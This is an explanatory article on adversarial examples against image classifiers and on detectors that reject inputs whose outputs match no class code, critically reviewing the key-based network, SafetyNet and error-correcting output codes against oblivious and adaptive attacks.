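# Detecting adversarial examples by matching a classifier's output to class codes, and how such detectors fare against adaptive attack

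## What is an adversarial example, and how can a class have a code?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately and slightly changed so that a machine-learning classifier gets it wrong. The usual illustration is a photograph that looks the same to a person after the change but gets a different label from the classifier. Researchers have tried two kinds of remedy: training the classifier to give the right answer anyway, or building a detector that spots the altered input and rejects it. In one family of detectors, the network outputs a short string of bits instead of a single label. Each class has its own string, called its code, and the detector rejects any input whose output matches no class's code. Whether this works depends a great deal on what the attacker knows.

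### The classifier and the altered input

An image classifier is a function that takes an image (a list of pixel values between 0 and 1) and returns one of k classes. A neural network does this by computing k numbers called logits, one per class. The softmax function converts the logits into positive numbers that add up to one, which can be read as probabilities. The class with the largest number becomes the label.

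Two image sets come up often. MNIST has 70,000 greyscale pictures of handwritten digits, 28 pixels square, and CIFAR-10 has 60,000 colour pictures, 32 pixels square, of ten kinds of object, such as trucks. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, warn against testing a defence on MNIST alone, because some defences that helped a little on MNIST did nothing useful on the harder CIFAR-10 pictures.

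An adversarial example is an image x′ that is close to a correctly classified image x but gets a different label from the classifier. The attack is targeted if the attacker wants a particular wrong label and untargeted if any wrong label will do.

Norms measure how close an adversarial example is to the original image. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single pixel value, however many pixels change. The L2 norm is ordinary Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The perturbation budget, written ε, is the largest change the attacker may make under the chosen norm. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) used what are now the usual L-infinity budgets, 0.3 for MNIST and 8/255 (about 0.03) for CIFAR-10, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. The MNIST budget can be about ten times larger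 because its pixels are nearly all ink or no ink, and people can easily read the digits through heavy noise. An attacker who may change each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn every image the same uniform grey, so no classifier could tell them apart.

L2 budgets are less settled. Mądry and colleagues tried a range, up to 6 on MNIST and up to 100 on the 0-to-255 scale (roughly 0.4 on a 0-to-1 scale) on CIFAR-10. At 4.5 on MNIST, they judged the changes big enough to alter which digit a person would see. An L2 distance of 4.5 allows an attacker to switch about twenty pixels from black to white, which is enough to draw or erase a stroke. An L-infinity budget of 0.3 allows a larger L2 distance, 8.4 if all 784 pixels change by the full amount, but it prevents the attacker from concentrating the change in a few pixels.

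Serban, Poll and Visser (2018), in *Adversarial Examples*, doubt that small changes matter much for security. They argue that in most deployments no person is looking at the input, and that somebody who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign could cover the sign. This seems right, but a fixed limit on the size of the change is still the only practical way to compare defences.

### How attackers find them

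Most attacks use the gradient. The attacker picks a loss, a number that is large when the network is wrong, and computes how that number would change if each pixel went up or down a little. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, takes one step of full size:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(x, y))

where y is the true label. Every pixel moves by exactly ε in whichever direction raises the loss. Goodfellow and colleagues explain why so crude a step works. If a unit in the network adds up n inputs with weights of average size m, a change of ε in each input, aligned with the weights, shifts the sum by εmn. That shift grows with the number of pixels while the largest single change stays at ε.

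Projected gradient descent (PGD) replaces FGSM's single step with many smaller ones. The attacker starts at a random point within the budget and clips the image back inside the budget after each signed step. Mądry and colleagues trained an ordinary CIFAR-10 network that labelled 95.2% of clean images correctly. Its accuracy fell to 32.7% under FGSM and 3.5% under PGD. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still describes PGD as the standard benchmark attack.

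FGSM and PGD limit the size of the change and raise the loss as much as they can within that limit. Other attacks look for the smallest change that flips the label. DeepFool, by Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), treats the network as if it were linear near the current image, so that flat surfaces separate the classes. It computes the shortest step to the nearest surface, takes it, and repeats until the label flips. The resulting changes were about five times smaller than FGSM's on average.

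The attack from Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, minimises a sum of two terms, the size of the change plus a constant c times

f(x′) = max( max over i ≠ t of Z(x′)ᵢ − Z(x′)ₜ , −κ )

Here Z(x′)ᵢ is the logit for class i and t is the class the attacker wants. The term falls as the logit for t rises relative to the largest other logit, and stops falling once t leads by κ. When κ is zero, the image only just crosses into the wrong class. A higher κ produces a more confident mistake but requires a bigger change to the image. A search over c finds the smallest change that still succeeds. Carlini and Wagner used logits because probabilities worked poorly. For one loss built on probabilities, the gradient was around 2⁻²⁰ near the original image and 2⁻¹ at the adversarial example, so no single c worked throughout the optimization.

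An attacker who cannot compute gradients can use a transfer attack, in which the attacker trains a substitute network on similar data, attacks that, and tries the resulting images on the target. This often works because separately trained networks tend to make the same mistakes. The attacker can also query the target directly. HopSkipJump (Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, 2019) needs only the output label. It starts from an image that already gets the wrong label and moves it towards the original until it reaches the boundary between the right and wrong labels. It then tries many tiny random changes, records which ones keep the wrong label, and averages them into an estimate of the gradient direction. It steps in that direction, searches back to the boundary, and repeats.

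Query attacks can also check the results of gradient attacks. Mądry and colleagues could not find L2 adversarial examples for their MNIST network with PGD, even at a budget of 4.5, but an attack that used only labels showed that the network was much more fragile. PGD probably failed because the network had learned filters that cut pixel values off at a threshold, which left no useful gradient. Researchers call this gradient masking, where adversarial examples still exist but gradient attacks fail to find them.

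### What the attacker knows

A white-box attacker knows everything, including the network's weights and the details of any defence. A black-box attacker can only query the model or build a substitute for it. Definitions of a grey-box attacker, who falls between the two, vary. The review *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* (2021) defines one as having partial knowledge, such as the training data. *Detecting Adversarial Examples via Key-based Network* (Zhao, Fu and colleagues, 2018), whose detector compares output bits with secret class codes, uses a more specific definition: the attacker knows the original network and how the defence works, and lacks only the defence's own parameters. This second definition is the one that matters for codes, because the code itself can be the secret.

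Attacks also differ in whether they take the defence into account. An oblivious attack targets the undefended classifier. An adaptive attack is designed for a particular defence, typically with a new loss that rewards fooling the classifier and the detector at once. In 2017, Carlini and Wagner tried both kinds of attack on a rebuilt version of a detector by Grosse and colleagues. The detector gives the network an extra class meaning "adversarial" and trains it on attacked images. On MNIST it caught 98.5% of the images made by an oblivious attacker. When Carlini and Wagner ran the same attack directly on the defended network, the attack succeeded every time. The average L2 change rose from 2.05 to 2.26, so the defence's only effect on this attack was to increase the distortion by about 10%.

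Adaptive evaluation has since become the norm, but *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) showed that better-designed attacks could still break thirteen published defences, nearly all of which came with an adaptive evaluation. A high detection rate against oblivious attacks is therefore a minimum requirement and only weak evidence of security.

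### Correcting and rejecting

Training a network to label attacked images correctly is more ambitious than detecting them. Mądry and colleagues trained networks on PGD examples, and these networks kept 89.3% accuracy on MNIST and 45.8% on CIFAR-10 against the strongest white-box attacks they tried. Most other attempts of the time did worse or failed, and Carlini and Wagner say this is why researchers turned to detection.

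Rejecting an adversarial example looks easier than correcting it, since a detector only has to recognize that something is wrong, not work out what the image really shows. But any rule strict enough to reject altered images will also reject some unaltered ones, a problem that correction does not have. A class code is unusual because it can be used for either purpose, depending on how one handles a string that matches no code.

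### Giving each class a code

Output codes are older than adversarial examples. *Solving Multiclass Learning Problems via Error-Correcting Output Codes* (Dietterich and Bakiri, 1995) used them to improve accuracy on ordinary inputs, borrowing an idea from engineers who send messages over noisy lines. The method uses a table called the code matrix, with one row per class and one column per bit. Each column splits the classes into two groups, 0 and 1 (a label partition), and the network's task for that column is to decide which group an input belongs to. Each row is the codeword of its class, the string of answers that a perfect network would produce for inputs in that class.

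To classify a new input, the network produces one bit for each column, and a decoder compares the resulting string with every row. The Hamming distance between two strings is the number of positions in which they differ, and nearest-codeword decoding picks the row at the smallest distance. In Dietterich and Bakiri's example of a six-bit code for handwritten digits, if the network produces 110001, the closest row is 110000, one bit away, so the decoder picks the digit 4.

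If the two closest rows differ in d bits, the decoder can correct up to ⌊(d − 1)/2⌋ wrong bits, because the true codeword is still the nearest. Dietterich and Bakiri's 15-bit code for ten digits has d = 7, so it can correct any three errors. If the code is used only to detect errors, it can catch any six, because turning one codeword into another takes at least seven.

Ordinary "one-hot" labels are also a code, in which class 1 has the string 1000…, class 2 has 0100…, and so on. Any two of these strings differ in exactly two places, so d = 2 and the code cannot correct any errors. An ordinary classifier picks the class with the largest logit without checking whether its outputs look like a valid string, so it returns some class for every input.

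A good code needs more than distance between its rows. Dietterich and Bakiri also require the columns to differ from one another and from one another's opposites. If two columns split the classes the same way, a network will make the same mistakes on both, and the extra distance between rows won't help. They say the method fails unless errors in different bits are somewhat independent. The ordinary errors they studied were independent enough for the method to help. On NETtalk, a task of pronouncing English words letter by letter, decision trees got 74.3% of letters right with a long code and 70.0% without one. But an attacker chooses the error in an adversarial example and doesn't have to spread the wrong bits at random.

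They also came close to using codes to reject inputs. They note that a machine that reads postcodes should pass doubtful envelopes to a person, and they measure doubt by comparing the distances to the nearest and second-nearest codewords. If the two distances are almost equal, the answer is unreliable.

### Four classes and five bits

With k classes there are 2ᵏ⁻¹ − 1 useful columns, after discarding opposites and the column that puts every class in the same group. Four classes allow seven. Using all seven puts every pair of rows at distance 4, and dropping any two of them brings the closest pair down to 2. (Repeating columns can reach 3 with five bits, but then the network is learning the same split twice.) Here is one choice of five, for a classifier of cats, dogs, ships and trucks:

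| Class | Cat or dog? | Cat or ship? | Cat or truck? | Cat? | Dog? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Dog | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Ship | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Truck | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose the classifier receives an unaltered photograph of a ship, and its five raw outputs are −2.1, 3.4, −1.8, −4.0 and −2.7. Reading positive as 1 and negative as 0 gives 01000. This matches the ship's row exactly, so the detector accepts the image and labels it a ship. A codeword used to accept or reject inputs in this way is often called a signature.

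If an attacker alters the photograph so that the first output rises above zero, the string becomes 11000, which matches no class's row. Under the exact-match rule, the detector rejects the image. Nearest-codeword decoding would instead pick the closest row, which is the ship's at one bit away, and the answer "ship" happens to be correct. The other rows are two or three bits away. A detector can also accept strings within a set tolerance of a row, such as one bit. It then accepts unaltered images that produce a single wrong bit, but it also accepts adversarial images that come within one bit of a row.

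A code this short does not always allow repair. If the altered photograph gives 01100 instead, the string is one bit from both the ship's row and the truck's, so the decoder cannot choose between them. The exact-match rule still rejects it. But if the attacker flips both the second and third bits of the ship's code, the output is 00100, which is the truck's row, and the detector accepts the image as a truck.

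## How does a detector built on random label partitions work?

Anyone who knows the four-class table above can work out which bits to flip, so Zhao and colleagues proposed filling the table at random and keeping it secret. Their detector, the key-based network, trains on normal images only. On MNIST it caught between 94% and 99% of the altered images they tested. All of those images came from attacks on a different, undefended network, so the result is weak evidence of how the detector would perform against an attacker who takes the code into account.

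### The table as a key

The idea comes from cryptography, where the encryption method can be public as long as the key stays secret. To raise the loss on an image, an attacker has to know what the network's outputs stand for. In an ordinary classifier this is easy because each output is the score of one class. Zhao and colleagues therefore treat the label as the message to protect and the code table, which turns each label into a string of bits, as the key.

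The table is a code matrix with one row for each of the ten digits. Dietterich and Bakiri chose rows that were far apart, but here the rows are random. They only have to be different from each other, so that each valid string identifies one label. Two digits could therefore have strings that differ in a single bit. The paper's illustration uses seven bits, which allows 128 strings. Ten of these belong to digits, and any of the other 118 marks the input as adversarial.

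For each column, the network learns to separate the digits into two arbitrary groups, such as 0, 3, 4 and 8 in one and the remaining six in the other. Those four digits have no obvious shape in common, so the network more or less has to recognize each digit to group it correctly.

"Key-based" has another meaning in this literature. In *Block-wise Image Transformation with Secret Key for Adversarially Robust Defense* (2020), the key controls a transformation of the image just before it enters the model and is unrelated to class codes.

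### Replacing the output layer

Zhao and colleagues start from an ordinary digit classifier, with three convolutional layers (which slide small filters across the image), one fully connected layer and a softmax. They train it on all 60,000 MNIST training images. Then they remove the layer that produces the ten logits, along with the softmax, and put in a layer with one output per code bit. The hidden layers keep the same structure. They retrain the network with a squared loss:

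L = (1/nt) Σᵢ Σⱼ ( fⱼ(xᵢ) − cⱼ(yᵢ) )²

Here n is the number of images in a training batch and t is the number of bits in the code. The network's jth output for image xᵢ is fⱼ(xᵢ), and cⱼ(yᵢ) is the jth bit of the code for that image's true label. (The printed formula has a minus sign in front, which must be a slip, since minimising it would drive the outputs away from the code.)

In the four-class example, the ship's code is 01000. If the five outputs for a photograph of a ship are 0.1, 0.8, 0.2, 0.0 and −0.1, the squared errors are 0.01, 0.04, 0.04, 0 and 0.01, and the loss is their average, 0.02. Training adjusts the weights to reduce this loss. The outputs then have to be rounded to get bits. The paper doesn't specify a cut-off, but the natural one is 0.5, halfway between the two targets. With that cut-off, these outputs round to 01000, the ship's code.

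To judge a new image, the detector runs it through the network once, looks up the resulting string in the table, and rejects the image if the string isn't there. The paper describes the check as a match "within certain precision level", which would allow some tolerance, but it counts only exact matches when computing accuracy.

Rejecting an image is only useful if the system can do something else with it. The survey *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* (2020) notes that a cloud storage service can decline to label a picture, while a self-driving car may not be able to ignore an input that could be an important traffic sign.

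Many other detectors learn from examples of attacks, which tends to limit them to those attacks. Serban and colleagues describe one by Gong, Wang and Ku that was almost perfect on one type of attack but did not carry over to others, or even to different settings. The key-based network can't overfit to an attack in this way, but no part of its training teaches it to answer an altered image with an invalid string.

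### Why would an altered image give an invalid string?

The squared loss gives a partial answer. For a given image x, the output that minimises the expected squared error on bit j is

fⱼ(x) = Σ_y p(y | x) · cⱼ(y)

This sum is the average of the classes' jth bits, weighted by the probability of each class given the image. If one class has a probability above one half, the sum is above one half wherever that class's code has a 1, and below one half wherever it has a 0, because the other classes' probabilities total less than one half. Every bit therefore rounds to that class's bit, so the whole string is a valid codeword, whatever codes the table contains.

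A network that met its training goal perfectly would reject only images for which no class has a probability of at least one half. An ordinary softmax classifier could apply much the same rule by rejecting low-confidence answers. The detector can catch a confident mistake only if the bits go wrong separately, producing a string that doesn't fit any single set of class probabilities. If the hidden layers represent an altered image of a ship just as they would a truck, all the bits will match the code for "truck" and the detector will accept the image.

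Zhao and colleagues instead argue from geometry that changing what the outputs mean moves the boundaries between classes, which changes the directions in which a small step leads to a mistake. An attacker who works out those directions from the original network will get the wrong ones. They contrast this with gradient masking, where the dangerous directions stay the same but are hidden from the attacker. I think the contrast is fair, but by this account the key-based network still has dangerous directions of its own, so the defence depends on the attacker not finding them.

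### The test on MNIST

On the 10,000 unaltered test images, the ordinary network (the baseline) got 99.25% right and the key-based network got 98.62%, so errors rose from 75 to 138. The key-based network's answer counts as correct only if its output string exactly matches the code of the true digit. Its 138 errors include both rejections and wrong digits, which the paper doesn't separate, so the false rejection rate is at most 1.38%.

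Zhao and colleagues then took the test images that the baseline had labelled correctly and altered them with three attacks on the baseline: FGSM, an L-infinity version of DeepFool, and Carlini and Wagner's untargeted L2 attack. They passed the altered images to the key-based network.

| Attack on the baseline | Fooled the baseline | Detected by the key-based network |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM, ε = 0.2 | 49.60% | 96.26% |
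| FGSM, ε = 0.3 | 88.52% | 99.31% |
| DeepFool | 99.35% | 97.83% |
| Carlini-Wagner, κ = 0 | 100% | 95.66% |
| Carlini-Wagner, κ = 0.1 | 100% | 94.86% |
| Carlini-Wagner, κ = 0.2 | 100% | 94.14% |

These attacks are oblivious because the baseline has no code for an attacker to target. They are also transfer attacks with respect to the detector.

An altered image counts as detected if the key-based network rejects it or gives the right digit. The only misses are images whose string equals the code of a wrong digit. This is a reasonable measure of safety, because a right answer does no harm, but it doesn't separate the effect of the code from the ordinary failure of attacks to transfer between networks. DeepFool and the Carlini-Wagner attack barely push an image across the baseline's boundary, so a separately trained network may well still read the image correctly. The obvious control is to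 show the same images to a second ordinary network and count how many it gets right. The researchers trained three more ordinary networks to test how often different networks agree on noisy images, but they report no attack results for them, so we can't tell how much of the 95% is due to the code.

The settings for the Carlini-Wagner attack add to this doubt. Since κ is a lead in logits, a value of 0.2 makes the wrong class only about 1.22 times as probable as the runner-up (e^0.2 ≈ 1.22), so even the most confident of these images are close to the baseline's boundary. Even within this narrow range, misses rose by about a third, from 4.34% to 5.86%. The paper reports no results for larger κ, where more of the mistakes would probably transfer.

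FGSM shows the opposite pattern, and the detector catches more images at the larger budget. One likely reason is that FGSM at 0.3 covers the digit in heavy noise, so the outputs scatter into strings that match no class code.

The FGSM result at 0.2 is also hard to interpret, because about half of the altered images never fooled the baseline. The paper defines an adversarial example as one that causes a mistake, which would restrict the detection rate to the images that fooled the baseline, but elsewhere it uses the term for every altered image. If the 96.26% detection rate covers all altered images, the 3.74% that went undetected could all be among the 49.60% that fooled the baseline, so the detector may have missed as many as 7.5% of the successful attacks. For the other rows, the two definitions give nearly the same figure. The paper also doesn't state the code length used for these results,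 though a separate experiment tried lengths from 5 to 60 bits.

### Attacks that the paper did not try

The key-based network is meant to withstand a grey-box attacker, who can do more than attack the baseline. For example, the attacker could train another key-based network with a different random table and attack that. This would at least produce images aimed at a network that learned label partitions.

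An attacker could also target the hidden layers. Zhao and colleagues say that the attacker knows all the network's parameters except those of the key-based layer. If that is literally true, the attacker could alter an image of a 4 until the values in the last hidden layer match those for a genuine 9. The secret layer receives only those values, so it would output the code for 9 without the attacker needing the key. Whether this would work on their network depends on how far retraining changed the hidden layers, which they do not specify.

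Serban and colleagues credit the method with "good performance on iterative and adaptive attacks". They are right about iterative attacks, since DeepFool and the Carlini-Wagner attack both take many steps, but wrong about adaptive ones, because no attack in the method's paper used the code, the detector's gradients or a copy of the detector with another table. Their survey also marks the key-based network as "defeated" without citing a source, but it gives the same mark to fourteen of the fifteen detectors it lists. The key-based network isn't among the detectors that the survey names as defeated by Carlini and Wagner. The later version, *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition*, drops the claim about adaptive attacks and accurately reports only good results on small data sets, with no test on harder problems.

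### SafetyNet reads its code from hidden units

*SafetyNet* (Lu, Issaranon and Forsyth, 2017), a detector from the year before, did face adaptive attacks. It reads a code from inside an ordinary classifier instead of training a network to output one. The classifier contains ReLUs, units that output zero when their input is negative and otherwise pass it on unchanged. SafetyNet compares each value in a late layer of these units with a threshold, which gives a string of bits that roughly records which units are active for a given image. A variant uses more thresholds to sort each value into four levels. The hypothesis is that adversarial images produce patterns of activity in late layers that natural images don't.

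Nobody assigns these strings to classes, so there is no table to match. A support vector machine, a standard method for separating two groups, compares the new string c with strings cᵢ stored from training:

f(c) = Σᵢ αᵢ yᵢ exp( −‖c − cᵢ‖² / 2σ² ) + b

Each yᵢ is +1 or −1, depending on whether the stored string came from a natural or an adversarial image. The weights αᵢ and the offset b come from training, and σ sets how close a stored string must be to influence the result. The sign of f determines whether the detector classifies an image as natural or adversarial. Because some stored strings come from adversarial images, SafetyNet needs such images for training, unlike the key-based network. However, it handled unfamiliar attacks better than a detector made from a small neural network.

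Lu and colleagues tested SafetyNet on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Some of their attacks tried to fool the classifier and the detector together. Depending on the attack, between 6.9% and 22.0% of the resulting images on CIFAR-10, and between 13.0% and 45.3% on ImageNet, got a wrong label and passed the detector. They then added a rule that rejects an image if the probabilities of its top two classes are too close. This cut the CIFAR-10 range to between 3.4% and 9.9% but also rejected 7.2% of unaltered images. On ImageNet the rule rejected 11.0% of unaltered images, and up to 23.2% of the attacks still got through.

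Another of their experiments shows how little a test with an oblivious attack can reveal. The task was to tell whether a photograph with a depth map showed a real scene. With no attack, 9.7% of fake scenes passed as real. An attack that ignored the detector raised this only to 9.9%, while one that took the detector into account raised it to 16.3%.

Even these adaptive results may overstate the detector's robustness. Thresholding destroys the gradient, and a small σ makes the support vector machine's output almost flat except near a stored string. Lu and colleagues regard hidden gradients as a strength, but this is gradient masking, so an attack's failure to find an adversarial example is only weak evidence that none exists. They did try replacing the threshold with a smooth curve and widening σ to give the attacker a usable gradient, but they acknowledge that such smoothing can approximate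 the real detector poorly.

SafetyNet caught adversarial images more easily when the classifier was more confident in the wrong label, while the key-based network missed slightly more as the attack's confidence parameter κ rose. This makes sense if SafetyNet examines the network under attack, where a stronger attack leaves clearer signs. The key-based network receives images made to fool another network, and more confident mistakes are more likely to transfer.

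### Later work on random partitions

Zhao and colleagues describe the key-based network in a preprint, and no later work appears to test the detector on harder images or against an attack designed around its code. In *Toward Universal Detection of Adversarial Examples via Pseudorandom Classifiers*, Zhu, Dong and colleagues (2024) also borrow from cryptography, and they too object to detectors that depend on the attacks chosen for training.

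*A cryptographic approach to black box adversarial machine learning* (Shi, Hsu and Bishop, 2019) describes the most similar method. Its classifier also uses a secret, random code table and declines to label an image whose string is too far from every row. It doesn't require an exact match, but picks the nearest row as long as fewer than rM of the code's M bits differ, where r is a fraction below one third. If r is not larger than the usual error rate of a single bit, the classifier will reject too many unaltered images, but a larger r also makes a wrong row easier to reach. Two random rows differ in half their bits on average, so an attacker normally has to flip a large share of them.

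Shi and colleagues also train a separate classifier for every column, whereas the key-based network uses one set of hidden layers for all its bits. An attacker can't fool every bit by copying the values of one shared hidden layer, because each classifier has learned its own features for its own split of the classes. But the defender has to train and run M classifiers instead of one.

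## How often can an attacked input match a valid code?

An altered image gets past a code-matching detector only if its output string equals the code of a wrong class. If altered images produced random strings, we could calculate the odds of that by counting. Real outputs are far from random, but the random case shows how much protection the code could add by itself. The odds below are calculated, not measured, unless a paper is named beside them.

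### Counting the valid strings

If each of k classes has its own n-bit code, a random n-bit string matches one of them with probability k/2ⁿ. With ten classes and seven bits, that is 10 in 128, or 7.8%. One of the ten codes belongs to the correct class, so the chance of matching a wrong class's code is 9 in 128, or 7.0%. An attacker whose inputs produced random outputs would need about fourteen tries to get such a match. With 20 bits, 10 of 1,048,576 strings are valid, or about one in 105,000.

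Each extra bit halves the chance that a random string matches a valid code, and doubling the number of classes doubles it. With ImageNet's 1,000 classes and a 20-bit code, about one random string in 1,050 would match. The pseudorandom classifiers of 2024 use five-bit codes with exactly two 1s, so 10 of the 32 possible strings are valid.

Tolerance makes a match much easier. In a 20-bit code, 20 strings differ from a given codeword in one bit and 190 differ in two. A detector that forgives two wrong bits therefore accepts 211 strings per class and 2,110 in all, or 0.20% of the total. (This assumes that all the codewords are at least five bits apart, so that no string is within two bits of two classes.)

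Tolerating errors is useful because unaltered images also produce wrong bits. If each bit is independently wrong on 1% of unaltered images, all n bits are right with probability 0.99ⁿ, which shrinks as the code gets longer. The table shows both kinds of failure for ten classes.

| Code length | Random strings accepted, exact match | Unaltered images rejected, exact match | Random strings accepted, two wrong bits allowed | Unaltered images rejected, two wrong bits allowed |
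|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 7.8% | 6.8% | not possible | not possible |
| 10 | 0.98% | 9.6% | 54.7% | 0.01% |
| 15 | 0.03% | 14.0% | 3.7% | 0.04% |
| 20 | 0.001% | 18.2% | 0.20% | 0.10% |

Under exact matching, a longer code stops more random strings but rejects more good images. A long code with a small tolerance does well on both counts, as the last row shows. Seven bits can't hold ten codewords that are five bits apart. *The Reliability Function of Error-Correcting Output Codes with Noisy Binary Classifiers* (2026) cites a 2021 result that the error rate of nearest-codeword decoding falls exponentially with code length. That result also assumes that the bits err independently.

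For a given distance between codewords, a detector that corrects more errors rejects fewer bad strings. The 15-bit code from Dietterich and Bakiri can correct any three errors. A detector that corrected up to three errors would accept 576 strings per class, or 17.6% of all 15-bit strings across the ten classes.

### How far apart can the codewords be?

The distance between the two closest codewords limits how much tolerance a detector can afford. It is also the smallest number of bits that an attacker has to flip to turn one valid string into another. The Plotkin bound, from coding theory, gives its largest possible value for k classes and n bits:

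d ≤ ⌊ (n/2) · k/(k − 1) ⌋

The proof counts differences column by column. If a column has z zeros and k − z ones, then z(k − z) pairs of classes differ in that column, which is at most k²/4. The n columns together therefore contain at most nk²/4 differences. There are k(k − 1)/2 pairs of classes, and each pair needs at least d differences, so d is at most nk/(2(k − 1)).

For ten classes the bound is 3 at seven bits, 8 at 16 bits and 11 at 20 bits. Gupta and Amin (2020), in *Integer Programming-based Error-Correcting Output Code Design for Robust Classification*, used a solver to search for the best 20-bit table. It chose from the 511 useful columns under a rule that kept the columns different from one another. The solver found a table with distance 10 and proved that no table obeying the rule does better.

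Random tables, like the one in the key-based network, fall well short of this. Two random rows differ in half their bits on average, but ten classes make 45 pairs, and the code is weakest for the closest pair. In a random 20-bit table, the closest two rows are typically about five bits apart, and in roughly one table in four they are within four bits, which is too close for a tolerance of two. A random seven-bit table has, on average, two or three pairs of classes that differ in a single bit. The code offers no protection for such a pair, because one wrong bit turns one valid string into the other.

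Hadamard codes are the standard way to get large distances without a search. A Hadamard matrix is a square table of +1s and −1s in which any two rows differ in exactly half their positions. Sylvester's construction builds one by arranging four copies of a smaller one in a two-by-two block and reversing the signs in the bottom right copy. The 16-bit code has distance 8, the most the Plotkin bound allows for ten classes at that length. As the number of classes grows, the bound approaches half the code length, so Hadamard codes stay close to it.

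Verma and Swami (2019), in *Error Correcting Output Codes Improve Probability Estimation and Adversarial Robustness*, chose Hadamard codes for this reason. They had ten classes and 16 rows, so they used the first ten rows. They left the relationship between the columns to future work.

If the matrix comes from Sylvester's construction, the first column has the same value for all ten classes, so the network learns nothing from it. The 16 columns also fall into eight pairs, and the two columns in a pair agree on classes 0 to 7 and disagree only on 8 and 9. With digits as the classes, one column separates even digits from odd ones, and its partner does the same except that 8 and 9 swap sides. A change to the image that flips one of these bits will probably flip the other, so an attacker may not need eight separate successes to get from one row to another, even though the rows differ in eight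 bits.

Hamming distance is a poor guide to how different two columns are, because a column and its opposite differ in every position but divide the classes in the same way. Song, Kang and Tay (2019), in *Error-Correcting Output Codes with Ensemble Diversity for Robust Learning in Neural Networks*, therefore compare the divisions, not the bits, using a measure called variation of information:

VI(a, b) = H(a) + H(b) − 2·I(a, b)

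H(a) is the entropy of column a, which is largest when the column splits the classes evenly. I(a, b) is the information one column gives about the other. The measure is zero when two columns divide the classes the same way, even if their 1s and 0s are swapped. It is 1.44 bits for the even-odd column and its near-copy, and 1.94 bits for two even splits that share as little information as ten classes allow. Song and colleagues search for a table that keeps both the rows and the columns far apart.

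### Do the bits go wrong independently?

A good code table makes the tasks different, but it can't guarantee that the network's mistakes on them are unrelated. The best evidence on the key-based network comes from Zhao and colleagues, who trained it with codes of 5, 10, 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60 bits. Accuracy on unaltered MNIST digits, counting only exact matches with the right code, fell from 98.7% at 5 bits to 97.7% at 60.

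That is a much smaller fall than independent errors would produce. If five independent bits are all right 98.7% of the time, sixty such bits would all be right about 85% of the time (0.987¹²). That would mean roughly 1,450 failures among the 10,000 test images, but the network had about 230.

The individual bits might instead have become more accurate in the longer codes, but their error rate would have had to fall to about a seventh of its old value. It is much more likely that the bits are wrong on the same few images. They all depend on the same hidden layers, so a badly drawn 4 that those layers represent poorly will cause errors in many bits at once.

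A simple model shows how this could work. Suppose that 2.3% of the images are hard to read, that each bit has a 15% chance of being wrong on those, and that every bit is right on the rest. A 5-bit code then fails on 1.3% of images and a 60-bit code on 2.3%, as in the experiment. (Two invented numbers can always fit two measurements, so the model is only an illustration.)

When errors are shared, requiring an exact match to a long code reduces accuracy on unaltered images only slightly. Shared errors also make tolerating a few wrong bits much less useful. With independent errors, allowing two wrong bits out of 60 would cut failures from about 15% to under 0.1%. In the model with hard images, hard images have about nine wrong bits on average, so allowing two would let almost none of them match.

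For altered images, shared errors are bad news, since the detector can catch a confident mistake only if the bits go wrong separately.

In the experiment, detection improved with code length and exceeded 97% for all three attacks once the code was longer than 40 bits. A simple explanation is that a longer code gives any image, altered or not, more chances to get at least one bit wrong, which would also explain why accuracy on unaltered images fell. Zhao and colleagues say instead that a longer code is harder to decipher, but this can't explain the result because all the attacks targeted the ordinary network, which has no secret code.

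The remaining misses don't look like chance matches. With 40 bits, a random string would equal a wrong digit's code about once in 100 billion tries. A detection rate reported only as "above 97%" presumably means that a percent or two of the images still got through, and for each of those the network output all 40 or more bits of a wrong digit's code. In the main results, the detector missed between 4.3% and 5.9% of the Carlini-Wagner images, and random strings would match that often only if the code had seven bits or fewer. The paper doesn't state the code's length, but the network's 98.62% accuracy suggests that it is fairly short. Chance may therefore explain some of those misses, though probably not most of them.

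Zhao and colleagues also tested the network on 10,000 noisy images, made by adding random noise, up to half the full brightness range in each pixel, to 100 test digits 100 times each. The key-based network gave the same label as the ordinary network on 1,948 of them, so at least that many outputs were complete valid codes. Random strings would match a valid code that often only if the code had five bits or fewer. Three other ordinary networks agreed with the first one on 9,373 to 9,807 of the same images. Zhao and colleagues take the key-based network's low agreement as a sign that attacks won't transfer to it. But the detector also rejects or misreads most of the noisy digits that ordinary networks label consistently, and a user might well count the rejections as false alarms.

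Verma and Swami argue that correlated errors reduce the effective distance between codewords, because several bits tend to flip at once. They compared one network that outputs all 16 bits of a Hadamard code with four separate networks that output four bits each. Under a white-box PGD attack, the single network correctly classified 42.1% of MNIST images and 9.9% of CIFAR-10 images, while the four networks correctly classified 92.9% and 51.5%. The code was the same, so most of the gain probably came from making the bits less dependent on one another. Verma and Swami explain that an attack following the gradient finds changes that move many correlated outputs together. Zhang, Tondi and colleagues (2020), in *Challenging the adversarial robustness of DNNs based on error-correcting output codes*, later broke classifiers of this type with a stronger attack, even with one network per bit. Verma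 and Swami's results are therefore better evidence about how bits fail than about how secure the classifier is.

Gupta and Amin tried to measure the dependence between code bits. They trained 20 separate networks on CIFAR-10, one for each column of their code. For each pair of networks, they counted the images that both got wrong and divided by the number that both got right or both got wrong. This figure was almost ten times higher on PGD-altered images than on unaltered ones. They interpreted this as a rise in correlation, but the figure also rises when each network makes more mistakes. If two independent networks go from 10% errors to 25%, it rises from 1.2% to 10%, about eightfold. Their result therefore shows that an attack makes many bits wrong at once, but not that the bits became more dependent.

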